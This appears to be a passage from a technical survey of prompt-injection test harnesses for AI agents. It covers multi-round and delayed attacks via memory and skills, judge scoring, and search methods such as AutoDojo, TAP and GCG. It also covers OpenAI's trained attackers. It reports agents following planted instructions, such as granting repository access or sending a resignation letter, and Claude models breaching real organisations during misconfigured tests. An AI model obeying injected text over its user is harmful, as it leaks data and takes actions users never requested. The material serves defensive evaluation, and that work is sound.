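| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

If the researchers had stopped after one round, they would have found almost nothing. The pooled rate was still rising at round 15, so these figures also depend on the number of rounds.

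The difference between the first round and the last partly reflects how Jain and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised the scenarios in trial runs, aiming for tasks in which attacks could succeed over several rounds rather than at the first attempt. The table is good evidence that one-round tests can miss weaknesses, but the ratio might differ in tasks that weren't selected this way.

To test whether the attacker's memory mattered, the researchers repeated three scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies. It won none of 36 battles, while an attacker with the full history won 13 of 36. Both had 15 attempts per battle, so the number of attempts alone can't explain the difference.

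In a further experiment, the target also remembered the earlier rounds, so each battle became one continuing conversation. The attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17 with its instructions unchanged, and to 8 with instructions rewritten to suit a continuing conversation.

The fall from 31 to 17 attacker wins is limited evidence that memory protects a target, perhaps by letting it recognise an attacker who has already tried several times. Nearly all of the fall came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from meeting notes. The attacker's wins there dropped from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios, they fell from 13 to 11 and stayed at 5. The experiment also used only one attacking model, Opus, and a model better at gradual persuasion might benefit from a target that remembers.

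The 15-round figures also illustrate a problem with stopping a harness at the first success. Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026 gives success rates of 8.3–19.0%, corresponding to 121 wins, while the full paper gives 7.9–16.8%, corresponding to 108. The difference of 13 matches the number of battles that ended early on events that didn't meet the paper's final definition of success. Rescoring can remove those 13 wins, but it can't recover the rounds that never took place. If all 13 attackers had won in those rounds, the total would have returned to 121.

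### Injections that act in a later conversation

An agent can also save hostile text and act on it in a later session, as in stored cross-site scripting. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 1,896 test cases. Each delayed attack needs two user requests. The first leads the agent to read the attacker's text, and the second is harmless in itself but gives the planted text a chance to take effect.

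Between the two requests, the text can survive in the conversation history, in the agent's memory or in a skill that the agent has updated. The researchers tested three ways of using it:

- a planted instruction tells the agent to do something harmful during a later task;
- a planted request for information makes the agent first ask the user for a missing detail, then use the answer to cause harm;
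- a corrupted fact, such as the wrong product number, leads the agent to carry out a genuine request on the wrong object.

Every case also has a version in which the attack must succeed within a single request. The average success rates across seven models were as follows.

| Attack | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
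| Planted request for information | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The planted request for information shows most clearly why a harness needs to test more than one user request. It almost never worked within a single user request, but it worked in a quarter to two-fifths of the delayed cases. In one run, the user asked about coffee shops. The agent followed a note it had saved in a skill, asked the user for a private code repository's ID and a collaborator's name, gave that person access, and then listed the coffee shops.

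A model's results on single-request attacks also poorly predicted its results on delayed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions less often than DeepSeek-R1 when the attack had to succeed immediately (6.2% against 17.9%), but more often when the instruction had been saved in a skill (92.6% against 57.4%).

These rates assume that the user makes a suitable second request. A language model wrote those requests so that they could activate the planted text, while a real attacker would have to wait for one. The rates for corrupted facts are high, but an agent that uses a wrong product number hasn't necessarily followed anyone's instructions. Under MetaPI's owner-authority rule, some of these cases might count as ordinary false data, depending on who is entitled to supply the number.

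A harness that allows only one later request can also miss attacks that would have worked eventually. Li and colleagues took runs in which the agent had saved the hostile text but the attack had failed, then started a new session with another chance to trigger the attack. For instructions planted in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the share of saved texts that led to a successful attack rose from 41.0% to 85.6%, even though the attacker had added nothing new.

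When the researchers put other requests between the planting and the trigger, up to a total of 20, the effectiveness of corrupted facts in the conversation history fell from 62.7% to 40.7%. The effectiveness of those saved in skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

### Resets, snapshots and parallel runs

The harness restores the mailbox before every attempt so that the optimizer can test whether changing the injection changes the result.

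Restoring the mailbox between attempts isn't enough if the agent has a memory. Suppose that attempt 12 gets the email assistant to save a hostile note but not to forward the bank statement. The harness restores the mailbox and runs attempt 13 with a different text. The assistant reads its old note and forwards the statement, and the harness records the success under attempt 13. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, agents tried to save something to memory in 84.1% of the runs that tested planted instructions there, and in most of those runs the attack itself hadn't yet succeeded.

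A test of delayed attacks has to clear the conversation but keep the agent's memory. A general-purpose harness should therefore be able to separately reset the conversation, the agent's saved memory and skills, and the surrounding environment.

In DTap, setup scripts first fill the accounts in a simulated environment with realistic data, so that an inbox contains more than the attacker's email. Every environment has a reset endpoint, an address where the harness sends a command to load a chosen snapshot. A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment's complete state, such as its messages, files and payments, at a given moment. By loading one, the harness can return to the start of a task or go directly to a later point that an attack depends on.

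DTap also stores the task, the agent's system prompt and tools, and the full sequence of injections in a configuration file for each test case. With this file, another researcher can replay the attack against a different agent without rerunning the optimizer. Syros and colleagues similarly use a simulated web because posts on a live forum would change between attempts.

Resets also make it easier to run tests in parallel. DTap puts its environments in containers, isolated packages of software that a computer can start in many copies. Each rollout gets its own mailbox and bank account, so the agent in one rollout can't read injections or spend money from another. A harness can test many cases at once, but it must often run the attempts on each case in order, because an adaptive attacker needs the result of one attempt before it can write the next.

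### What a search costs

If the optimizer tries every candidate injection on every test case, the number of rollouts is

candidates × cases × repeats.

Testing 30 injections against the email assistant on 20 tasks, with five repeats, takes 3,000 rollouts. At 95,000 input tokens per rollout, as in the earlier example, that is 285 million tokens. Testing each injection once on every task takes only 600 rollouts, and running five repeats for the best three adds 300, for a total of 900. This approach could discard a good injection that does badly by chance in the first round.

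When the attacker writes new text for each case, the number of rollouts depends on the number of attempts per case instead of the number of candidates. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a language model for personal devices, describes a test on 949 AgentDojo cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 could revise each attack up to six times. At six attempts per case, the test needs at most 5,694 rollouts for one model and 17,082 for the three models the report compares.

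Stopping a search at the first success saves rounds mainly when the target is weak. The 945 battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* used 13,189 of a possible 14,175 rounds, a saving of only 7%, because most attackers never succeeded and continued to the last round. A developer whose agent becomes more secure should therefore expect the next test to take more rounds.

Those rounds required at least 26,378 model calls, one for the attacker and one for the target in each round. Jain and colleagues estimate the total at about 110 million tokens. The battles averaged 6.6 minutes and totaled 104 hours, so running them one after another would have taken more than four days. These targets gave a single answer and used no tools. Testing a target that makes ten calls in every rollout would require far more model calls.

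Building the environments can cost more than running them. DTap required about $120,000 of model access to generate attacks and prepare data, plus roughly 16,000 hours of work by 17 specialists over 20 months. Testing its 3,876 finished attacks once on each of the eight combinations of framework and model takes 31,008 rollouts.

### What stays random after a reset

A reset restores the environment but doesn't make the agent predictable. A language model normally chooses each token at random, with more likely tokens chosen more often, so the same email in the same mailbox can lead to different actions. DTap's environments are deterministic, meaning an action always has the same effect, but the agent can still choose different actions from one run to the next.

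An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. Jain and colleagues took the exact inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed each sequence three times against the model it had originally beaten, with a fresh session for every input. Under the same success check, 125 of the 186 replays succeeded (67.2%). The rate was 44.4% for Opus, 69.4% for GPT-5.4 and 73.7% for Gemini.

Any search can be expected to produce part of the shortfall, because an optimizer keeps the text that worked, and some texts work once by luck. A harness that reports the best injection it found should test that injection again with new rollouts.

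A harness could reduce randomness by changing the model's sampling settings, but it would then be testing a slightly different agent from the one people use. Repeating the runs costs more but preserves the agent's ordinary behaviour.

The environment can also be random. In most of their experiments, Li and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to generate the tools' outputs, which let them simulate 330 tools without writing a working version of each. But two runs may differ because the simulated tool returned something different. Live web pages cause a similar problem, since the harness can't restore a page that somebody else has edited. Saving a copy of the page solves this, though the copy slowly goes out of date.

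The hardest change to control is in the model itself. Companies can revise a hosted model or its default settings without changing the name researchers use to request it. In the conference scenario, Opus as attacker beat Gemini in 11 of 20 battles in one set of runs and in 47 of 60 in another, finished in July. The difference could be due to chance or to a change in either model. Jain and colleagues didn't independently verify which revision answered each call, so their records don't show which explanation is right. Researchers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by keeping the exact files.

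### Keeping the damage inside the test

An injection test tries to make an agent send data, move money or delete files, so a successful attack does real harm if the harness has connected the agent to real accounts. Resetting the target can't always undo that harm. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a coding agent that reviews a proposed change and finds a comment telling it to upload the user's private key. Restoring the files afterwards doesn't retrieve the key. A permission prompt might stop the upload if the user reads it, and a sandbox that blocks access to files outside the project would keep the agent from reading the key.

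DTap replaces services such as Gmail and PayPal with simulated ones, so tests don't use live accounts. The simulated tools keep the names, descriptions and input formats of the real ones, so the agent sees much the same interface. A payment changes only a record in the test environment, and the harness can reverse the change. An agent might still behave differently with the real service, which could ask for a second confirmation or block a suspicious transfer.

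*Adaptive Adversaries* goes further and executes no actions. In its smart-home scenario, the attacker wins if the target's written answer lists unlocking a door among the actions it has taken. Such a test can't affect anything outside it, but it also can't show whether the agent would have made a valid tool call, or whether other software would have stopped it.

Li and colleagues tested OpenCode, a real framework for coding agents, in a partly simulated environment. The agent could fetch live web pages, but it worked on synthetic data in an isolated workspace, and its web submissions went to a test service on the researchers' own system. Delayed attacks succeeded in 40.0% of 150 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The vulnerability therefore wasn't merely an effect of the simulated tools, although the test still gave the agent a cooperative simulated user.

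The separation between a harness and real systems depends on correct configuration. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Those evaluations tested hacking ability and did not use injection harnesses, but a similar mistake in a harness could turn a simulated theft into a real one.

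Fake data provides a second layer of protection. All the protected passwords, card numbers and customer records in *Adaptive Adversaries* are synthetic, so a leak caused by a mistake in the network settings wouldn't harm anyone. The email assistant could use the same precaution, since an invented bank statement wouldn't make the test easier for the attacker.

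## What the optimizer learns from each attempt

After each rollout, the harness sends information about the attempt to the optimizer. For the email assistant, this could be just whether the bank statement went to the attacker's address. The harness could also return the assistant's reply and tool calls, the reasoning it wrote before acting, or the probability it gave to each token. An outside attacker could obtain only some of this information.

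### Success or failure

The least informative signal is whether the attack succeeded, which real attackers can often learn. Ma and colleagues give the example of an injection that redirects a payment, where the attacker sees the money arrive. If no money arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the agent resisted the injection or never read it, and so can't count the failures. With other goals, such as deleting a file, the attacker might not even see the successes.

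A yes-or-no signal is enough when attacks work fairly often, but it gives an optimizer very little information against a strong target. Suppose an injection works on the email assistant once in 200 attempts. If the optimizer tries it 50 times, all 50 attempts will fail 78% of the time. If a revision doubles the success rate to one in 100, another 50 attempts will still all fail 61% of the time, so the optimizer usually can't detect the improvement.

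Failures are even less informative when the target struggles with its ordinary work. Ma and colleagues left AgentDojo's Workspace tasks out of their tests because the long documents overwhelmed the agents, which completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of Workspace cases. Rewording the injection was unlikely to help in those failed cases, so the optimizer would have wasted much of its budget. The decision was reasonable, but it removed the largest of AgentDojo's four environments from the results.

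### Counting successes across user tasks

By default, AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues' harness, scores an injection by the number of user requests on which it works. An optimizer can learn more from this count than from a single success, which could be luck. An injection that works on 9 of 20 requests is probably better than one that works on 2. The count also favours text that doesn't depend on one particular request. However, scoring each candidate takes 20 rollouts, and the optimizer still can't rank the candidates if they all score zero.

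An outside attacker could get a rough version of this count by posting a hotel review that many people's agents read, then counting the payments that arrive. But the attacker wouldn't know whether nine payments came from 20 readers or 2,000. If the attacker changes the review and gets more payments the following week, the new text may be better or the hotel may have been busier. A harness avoids this problem by testing every candidate on the same requests.

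### Partial credit from a judge

A judge model can distinguish between failed attacks. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score each injection from 1 to 10. The judge read the user's request, the attacker goal, the injection, the tool calls needed for success and the target's first response. Its instructions set out roughly the following scale:

- 1–2: the target ignored or refused the injected instruction;
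- 3–4: it used the wrong tools or became suspicious;
- 5–6: it acknowledged the instruction but hesitated or asked for clarification;
- 7–8: it called a relevant tool with minor mistakes in the arguments;
- 9–10: it took the first correct step or clearly committed to the attacker's goal.

Suppose three injections all fail to make the email assistant send out the bank statement. The assistant ignores the first, asks the user about the second, and sends the wrong attachment in response to the third. A success check would record three identical failures, but a judge might score them 1, 5 and 7. The optimizer could then drop the first injection and work on the third.

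The optimizer in this study also received the target's full reply, any tool calls and standard advice that depended on the score. The score helped it choose which injection to develop, and the reply and tool calls helped it work out what to change. The harness could run an injection several times and average the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

An attacker can rent a judge model as easily as anyone else, but the agent's replies and tool calls are harder to get. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant sees neither. If the assistant is a public product, the attacker could open an account, test injections on their own copy, and see whatever the product shows its users. This wouldn't work for an agent that a company runs only for its staff.

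### State checks and judge models

A state check, such as AgentDojo's check functions, can confirm that money moved or a file disappeared, whatever the agent wrote. But it detects only the outcomes its designer anticipated. In the email example, the check looks for a message with the bank statement attached. If the assistant pasted the statement's contents into the message instead, the attacker would have the information, but the check would record the attack as a failure. A state check also can't detect harm that leaves the environment unchanged, such as a summary that falsely tells the user a meeting was canceled.

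State checks also don't register near misses. In one of Hofer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 read a tampered bill and noticed that the account number looked odd. It asked the user to confirm the payment but kept the attacker's details in its plan. A state check would find no success because no money had moved yet, but a hurried user might have approved the payment.

A judge can recognise near misses and harmful replies, but it may also count attacks that never reach their goal. Hofer and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's state checks. The judge had 100% recall, meaning that it caught every successful attack. Its precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that were correct, was only 52.3% when the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and 29.4% when it was GPT-5. Its overall accuracy was 53.1% and 85.9%. These figures imply the following breakdown of all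 the attacks it judged:

| Target | Correctly judged a success | Wrongly judged a success | Correctly judged a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 14% | 80% |

The judge labeled about 98% of the attacks on Qwen successful. A judge that labeled every attack successful would have been almost as accurate. Selection may explain part of this, because a search that relies on the judge's scores keeps the texts that score highly.

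The judge was better at recognising failures against GPT-5, but its 85.9% accuracy overstates its performance. Because 94% of attacks on GPT-5 failed, a judge that always answered "failure" would have been more accurate.

A harness that used this judge to calculate its attack success rate would have reported about 20% against GPT-5 on these attacks, while the rate from the state checks was about 6%. Hofer and colleagues used the judge only to guide the search and calculated their published rates with AgentDojo's checks. The judge's errors could still waste rollouts on unpromising texts, or end a search too early because the search stopped once the average score passed a threshold. The researchers think a better-calibrated judge could make the attacks substantially more effective, so their published rates may understate what this kind of search can do.

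### Raising the score without reaching the goal

The scale Hofer and colleagues used makes some false positives likely. Under its instructions, the judge must reward intent and must not penalise an agent for needing confirmation. An injection can therefore score a 9 by getting the email assistant to say it will forward the statement, even if the assistant never sends it. GPT-5 often asked a clarifying question instead of acting, which may account for some of its false positives.

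An optimizer keeps the texts with the highest scores, so if promises are easier to obtain than actions, it will gradually collect texts that produce promises. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. The judge also reads the injection, so a text might raise its score by influencing the judge instead of the target.

A stricter scale would give fewer points for promises but would also bring back some of the sparsity that partial credit was meant to fix. It's safer to let the judge rank the candidates and then confirm the best ones with a state check. If a goal leaves nothing for a state check to find, a person could review a sample of the judge's verdicts.

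### The target's reasoning

An agent's reply often doesn't reveal why an attack failed. Suppose the email assistant summarises the morning's mail twice, each time without mentioning the injection. In the first run, its reasoning shows that it treated the text as an advertisement. In the second, it considered forwarding the bank statement but decided that the accounts department would have used a different address. The second injection came much closer to succeeding, and the optimizer can use the reasoning to work out what to fix.

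Developers can record their own models' reasoning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read what it writes, but users of commercial models often can't see the reasoning. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the company doesn't disclose its browser agent's reasoning traces to outsiders, and that access to them gives its own attacking model an advantage.

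### Token probabilities and gradients

All the signals so far depend on what the target did in a particular run. Token probabilities also show how close it came to doing something else. The attacker chooses a desired reply, such as the assistant agreeing to forward the statement, and calculates

loss = −log P(desired reply | conversation containing the injection).

A lower loss means the target is more likely to give the desired reply. If a revision raises that probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, the loss falls by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), even though no practical number of rollouts would reveal the improvement. The optimizer can therefore make progress long before any attack succeeds.

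Gradients add an estimate of how the loss would change if the attacker replaced any one token of the injection with another. The optimizer can use these estimates to choose promising replacements without testing every possible one.

The reply the optimizer aims for is a stand-in for the attacker's real goal. Hofer and colleagues compared two such replies on Qwen3-4B, the exact tool call and a plain sentence agreeing to the action. The target went on to take the action in about 13% of attacks that aimed for the sentence, compared with about 5% of those that aimed for the tool call. The researchers attribute this to the strict format of tool calls, which use many tokens and stop working after small mistakes.

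In another experiment, the researchers replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones and changed nothing else. The random version did at least as well, with a success rate of about 33% compared with 25% for the gradient version. It also broke about 67% of the test cases at least once in four independent attempts, compared with 50%. This suggests that gradients added little on this 4-billion-parameter model, at least in the Slack and Workspace tasks tested. It doesn't show that token probabilities are useless, because both versions still chose among the suggestions by testing them.

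An outsider attacking a hosted model can't calculate its gradients, but could optimize an injection on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers. Hofer and colleagues optimized injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where fewer than 2% succeeded.

### When more feedback made attacks worse

Ma and colleagues varied how much feedback the optimizer received when attacking an agent that used GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard. PIGuard is a classifier that flags suspicious sentences in tool results so that the harness can remove them before the agent reads them. When the optimizer received only the count of successes, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded in 28.0% of cases. When it also received PIGuard's internal scores and information on whether PIGuard had removed each failed injection or the agent had ignored it, the success rate fell to 23.4%.

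They attribute this to the optimizer concentrating on getting its text past PIGuard, which made its injections worse at persuading the agent to act. This resembles the problem with judge scores. Passing the classifier is necessary for success but doesn't guarantee it, and an optimizer that receives a precise score for one step may neglect the others.

The evidence for a harmful effect is fairly weak. The researchers ran the comparison once, on one target with one defence, and the 4.6-point drop amounts to about 18 of 389 cases. Changing the model that wrote the injections moved the success rate by up to 3.1 points, which is not far short of that drop. Ma and colleagues say they don't treat small differences as findings. The result is better evidence that extra information doesn't automatically help than that it generally hurts.

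AutoDojo also tested giving the optimizer a separate success signal for each user request. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, this raised the success rate from 8.6% to 15.7% (from about 12 to 22 of 140 cases). The improvement may come from the more detailed signal and also from the optimizer now being able to adapt its text to each request. To use text adapted this way, a real attacker would need to know which request the agent was handling, and AutoDojo's default threat model assumes the attacker doesn't know this.

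The team that broke twelve defences in October 2025 gave its language-model optimizer much richer feedback, including the defences' internal scores and the agents' reasoning and tool calls. Ma and colleagues point out that the reported results also relied on advice from human experts. The high success rates therefore can't show how much the feedback contributed.

### OpenAI's attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

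ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker it had built to find prompt injections against this agent. The attacker is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

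A single attack involves several rounds of testing:

1. While reasoning about the problem, the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent to see what it would do if it came across that text.
3. The attacker receives a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. It revises the injection and runs the simulation again, repeating this several times before it submits a final attack.

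The attacker learns in two ways. During an attack, it uses the traces to improve one injection, but its weights stay the same. Over many attacks, reinforcement learning changes its weights, so it can start the next attack with a better injection.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful actions it wanted to find take many steps. An injection might influence the agent early in a run, but the success check can confirm the result only at the end. Reinforcement learning can work with such delayed and infrequent rewards. The traces also give the attacker more information about a failed attempt than the fact that it failed.

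The company says the attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. In the published example, the attacker put an email with an injection into a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

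OpenAI then uses successful attacks to train new versions of the browser agent to ignore the injected instructions and continue with the user's task. It prioritizes attacks that still work. It also uses the traces to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. If OpenAI sees a new kind of attack in real use, it can imitate the attack and add it to the same process. OpenAI had already released one agent trained this way to all Atlas users by the time of the announcement. According to The Decoder, the updated agent detects the injection in the resignation example and asks the user what to do.

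The announcement gives no success rates for the attacker, or for the agent before or after the update. OpenAI also published no code and didn't say which model it trained as the attacker, how many simulations each attack could use, or exactly what earned a reward. Its claim that the reasoning traces give its attacker an edge is plausible but hasn't been tested publicly. A useful experiment would train a second attacker that was told only whether each attack succeeded, and compare the two with the same query budget.

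The announcement also doesn't say how often the simulated agent behaved like Atlas. If the simulated agent is easier to fool, the attacker will learn injections that fail in the real browser, and if it is harder to fool, the attacker may abandon injections that would have worked.

### What OpenAI reported later

In July 2026 OpenAI published more about GPT-Red, which, like the Atlas attacker, is trained with reinforcement learning. According to the company's description, quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, while the models defending against it earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Requiring defenders to complete their tasks discourages them from refusing everything.

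OpenAI reported that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, while human red-teamers succeeded in only a small share (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026). GPT-Red also practised in simulation before attacking a working vending machine run by an AI agent, where it achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. Attacks developed in a simulator can therefore work on a live system, though this result is little evidence of how often they do.

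Outsiders have also bypassed Atlas's protections. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes research by Zenity, a cybersecurity company, in which the Atlas agent sent an unwanted message to all of a user's contacts. Zenity says it reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, shortly after the December announcement. Its researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the browser tools they tested. OpenAI says it has strengthened the protections since then, but the findings suggest that attackers can succeed without the private reasoning traces available to OpenAI's red-teaming model.

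## How the optimizer searches for a better injection

After each rollout, the optimizer has a score for one injection and selects the next one to test. It can't test them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^150 injections of 30 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the few hundred or few thousand texts to test.

### What the optimizer maximises

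Call the injected text x. If the attacker knows what the user will ask, the optimizer looks for the x that maximises

P(attacker goal | request, x).

If the attacker doesn't know the request, one text has to work on many of them. The optimizer then looks for the x that maximises

P(attacker goal | request 1, x) + … + P(attacker goal | request n, x).

Hofer and colleagues call a text optimized over many requests task-universal.

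The optimizer can't observe these probabilities, so it uses a substitute. AutoDojo counts successes, tree search uses a judge model's scores, and gradient search uses the probability of a chosen reply.

### Refinement by a language model

A language model can act as the optimizer by reading its earlier attempts and writing a better one. PAIR, a jailbreaking method, works this way, and Ma and colleagues place AutoDojo in the same family. AutoDojo's search has five steps:

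1. The harness scores a few seeds, which are attacks from earlier research. The seeds were AgentDojo's fixed template and texts from two other attack methods, TopicAttack and RL-Hammer.
2. The harness ranks the results on a leaderboard.
3. In the diagnosis step, the optimizer receives the top five entries and the document that will contain the injection. It considers why some entries worked, guesses what kind of defence the target has, and recommends a direction.
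4. In the generation step, it writes one new injection. Usually it changes one element of a leading entry, combines two entries, or rewrites one to match the surrounding document.
5. The harness tests the new text on every request in the set and adds the number of successes to the leaderboard.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat six times. If an approach stops producing improvements, a rule called the cycle-breaker makes the optimizer change strategy. The search returns the best new injection and never returns a seed unchanged.

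Here is how a run against the email assistant might go, with 20 user requests and invented scores.

| Text | Description | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed A | A blunt command | 3 |
| Seed B | An invented conversation that drifts towards the attacker's goal | 5 |
| Seed C | A text from a trained attacker | 0 |
| Iteration 1 | Seed B, shortened | 6 |
| Iteration 2 | The same conversation with an accounts record added | 9 |
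| Iteration 3 | Iteration 2 in the supplier's tone | 8 |
| Iteration 4 | Iteration 2 with a different sender | 8 |
| Iteration 5 | The accounts record alone | 12 |
| Iteration 6 | The record with an invoice number added | 11 |

Adding the record helps in iteration 2, but two further revisions of the combined text bring no further improvement. The cycle-breaker then forces a new approach, and the optimizer removes the conversation from the text. The search returns the text from iteration 5 after testing nine texts on 20 requests each, for a total of 180 rollouts.

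The difference between 12 and 11 successes means little. A text that works 55% of the time would score at most 8 or at least 14 in about a quarter of such tests. The improvement over the seeds is more convincing.

Ma and colleagues compare this process to evolution, with the leaderboard as the population and the number of successes as fitness. Ordinary evolutionary search makes many random changes and keeps the few that help. AutoDojo's optimizer proposes each change for a reason, and its designers use this to justify limiting it to six iterations.

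Against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by the PIGuard filter, the attack success rate was 26.0% with a budget of two iterations, 28.0% with six, and 30.8% with twelve. Most of the success therefore came from the seeds, the optimizer's instructions and its first drafts. The travel tasks were an exception, since most of the improvement on them came between the sixth and twelfth iterations.

### Tree and evolutionary search

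AutoDojo writes one new text at a time, so it can spend much of its budget on an unpromising idea. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several ideas in parallel. Hofer and colleagues adapted it from jailbreaking as follows:

1. The search starts from three roots, each the beginning of a separate line of attack.
2. An attacker model writes three new injections for each line.
3. The harness tries them on the target, and a judge model scores the responses.
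4. The search keeps the eight best injections and prunes the rest.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to a depth of five, or stops early if a text's average score passes a threshold.

The first level produces 9 injections. The search keeps 8 of them, so each of the four later levels produces 24, for a maximum of 105. Each line has its own conversation history, so the attacker model can refine one idea without mixing it with the others. The original TAP also removed off-topic texts before trying them, but Hofer and colleagues found that this didn't help with injections.

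Once TAP prunes a line, it can't return to it, even if one more revision would have worked. Monte Carlo tree search keeps every line available and decides how many attempts each deserves. In a common version, the search repeatedly chooses the text with the highest value of

(successes ÷ n) + √(ln N ÷ n),

where n is the number of attempts on that text and its descendants, and N is the total number of attempts. The first term favours texts that have worked, and the second favours texts that the search has rarely tried.

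Suppose text A succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and text B failed twice. Each text's value is its success rate plus a bonus, which gives A 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 and B 0 + 1.11 = 1.11. The search therefore picks B, creates a variation of it, runs the variation, and credits the result to the new text and every text it came from. If variations of B keep failing, B's bonus shrinks and the search returns to A.

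AgentVigil (2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search to injection templates. According to Ma and colleagues, it varies the templates and uses the target's behaviour to guide its next choice. Like TAP and AutoDojo, it needs only black-box access.

An evolutionary search can also use fixed rules to decide when to abandon an idea. In *NAAMSE*, Pai, Shah and Patel (2026) score the target's failures from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more serious ones. Below 50, their search moves to a different part of a large prompt collection. From 50 to 80, it looks for similar prompts, and from 80 upwards, it applies stronger changes. At 100, it treats the idea as exhausted and moves on. They sent the test prompts directly to the target, so their results concern the search method more than injections in tool data.

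The full method averaged 79.8 over ten iterations, compared with 42.9 without mutation and 54.8 with mutation alone. Pai and colleagues conclude that exploration and mutation work best together, but each average comes from a single run. The version without mutation also reached 100 once, so a researcher looking only for the worst failure would have found one just as severe without mutation. The three runs supposedly began with the same prompt, yet the mutation-only run scored 47.4 on its first iteration while the other two scored 80.4. Separating the method's effect from luck would require repeated runs.

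### Gradient search

GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, edits an injection one token at a time and needs white-box access. Hofer and colleagues placed 15 adjustable tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, leaving the instruction itself fixed. Each step worked like this:

1. Calculate the loss for the desired reply.
2. Use gradients to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss.
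3. Test 256 candidate replacements by calculating their actual loss.
4. Keep the best one and start again.

One run of the search took 800 steps and tested 204,800 candidates. Each test calculates the probability of a reply without running the agent through a task, so it takes much less compute than a rollout. The result is usually a readable instruction surrounded by strings of odd tokens.

On Workspace tasks, the success rate depended on where the tokens were placed. It was about 14% with the 30 tokens split between the two sides of the instruction, about 8% with all of them before it, and about 3% with all of them after it.

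GCG has a problem with tokenization, the process that divides text into tokens. Suppose the optimizer chooses the tokens "for" and "ward". An email carries only text, so the target's software receives "forward" and may turn it into one token. The target then gets a sequence the optimizer never tested, and a change that looked useful may do nothing.

Hofer and colleagues reduced this problem by converting each candidate sequence to text and back to tokens, and rejecting it if the tokens changed. They also limited the search to ordinary printable characters, which are more likely to pass unchanged through the formats that carry tool results. Both rules make the injection more robust but leave fewer possible improvements.

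A second problem is that a long tool call is less likely to come out entirely right than a short sentence. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a 95% chance of being right, a 10-token sentence has about a 60% chance, but a 40-token tool call has only about 13%.

This helps explain why optimizing for a sentence agreeing to the action worked better than optimizing for the exact tool call. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's weak results to unstable optimization. They also found that random replacements did at least as well as those chosen using the gradient, which supports their explanation.

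### Tree search compared with gradient search

Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG on AgentDojo. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of its four environments, giving 80 pairs. For each pair, they ran an optimizer four times from different random starting points and tested each resulting injection in six rollouts. For the task-universal versions, they optimized on a separate set of 18 pairs with no travel tasks.

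The table gives the share of rollouts in which the attack succeeded. GCG has no comparable result for GPT-5, whose weights are not public.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, one task | Qwen3-4B, universal | GPT-5, one task | GPT-5, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| TAP, with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GCG | 23.0% | 24.1% | – | – |

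With GPT-5 writing the attacks, TAP did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B. It was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task run, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG, and 2.4 hours for a universal run, compared with 21.9 hours. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an injection matters more than the exact choice of tokens.

TAP used a frontier model to write its text, while GCG could only rearrange tokens around a fixed instruction, so the comparison is partly between attacker models. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, universal TAP fell to 10.7%, well below universal GCG. TAP's advantage in universal attacks therefore depended on a strong attacker model, although single-task TAP beat GCG with either model.

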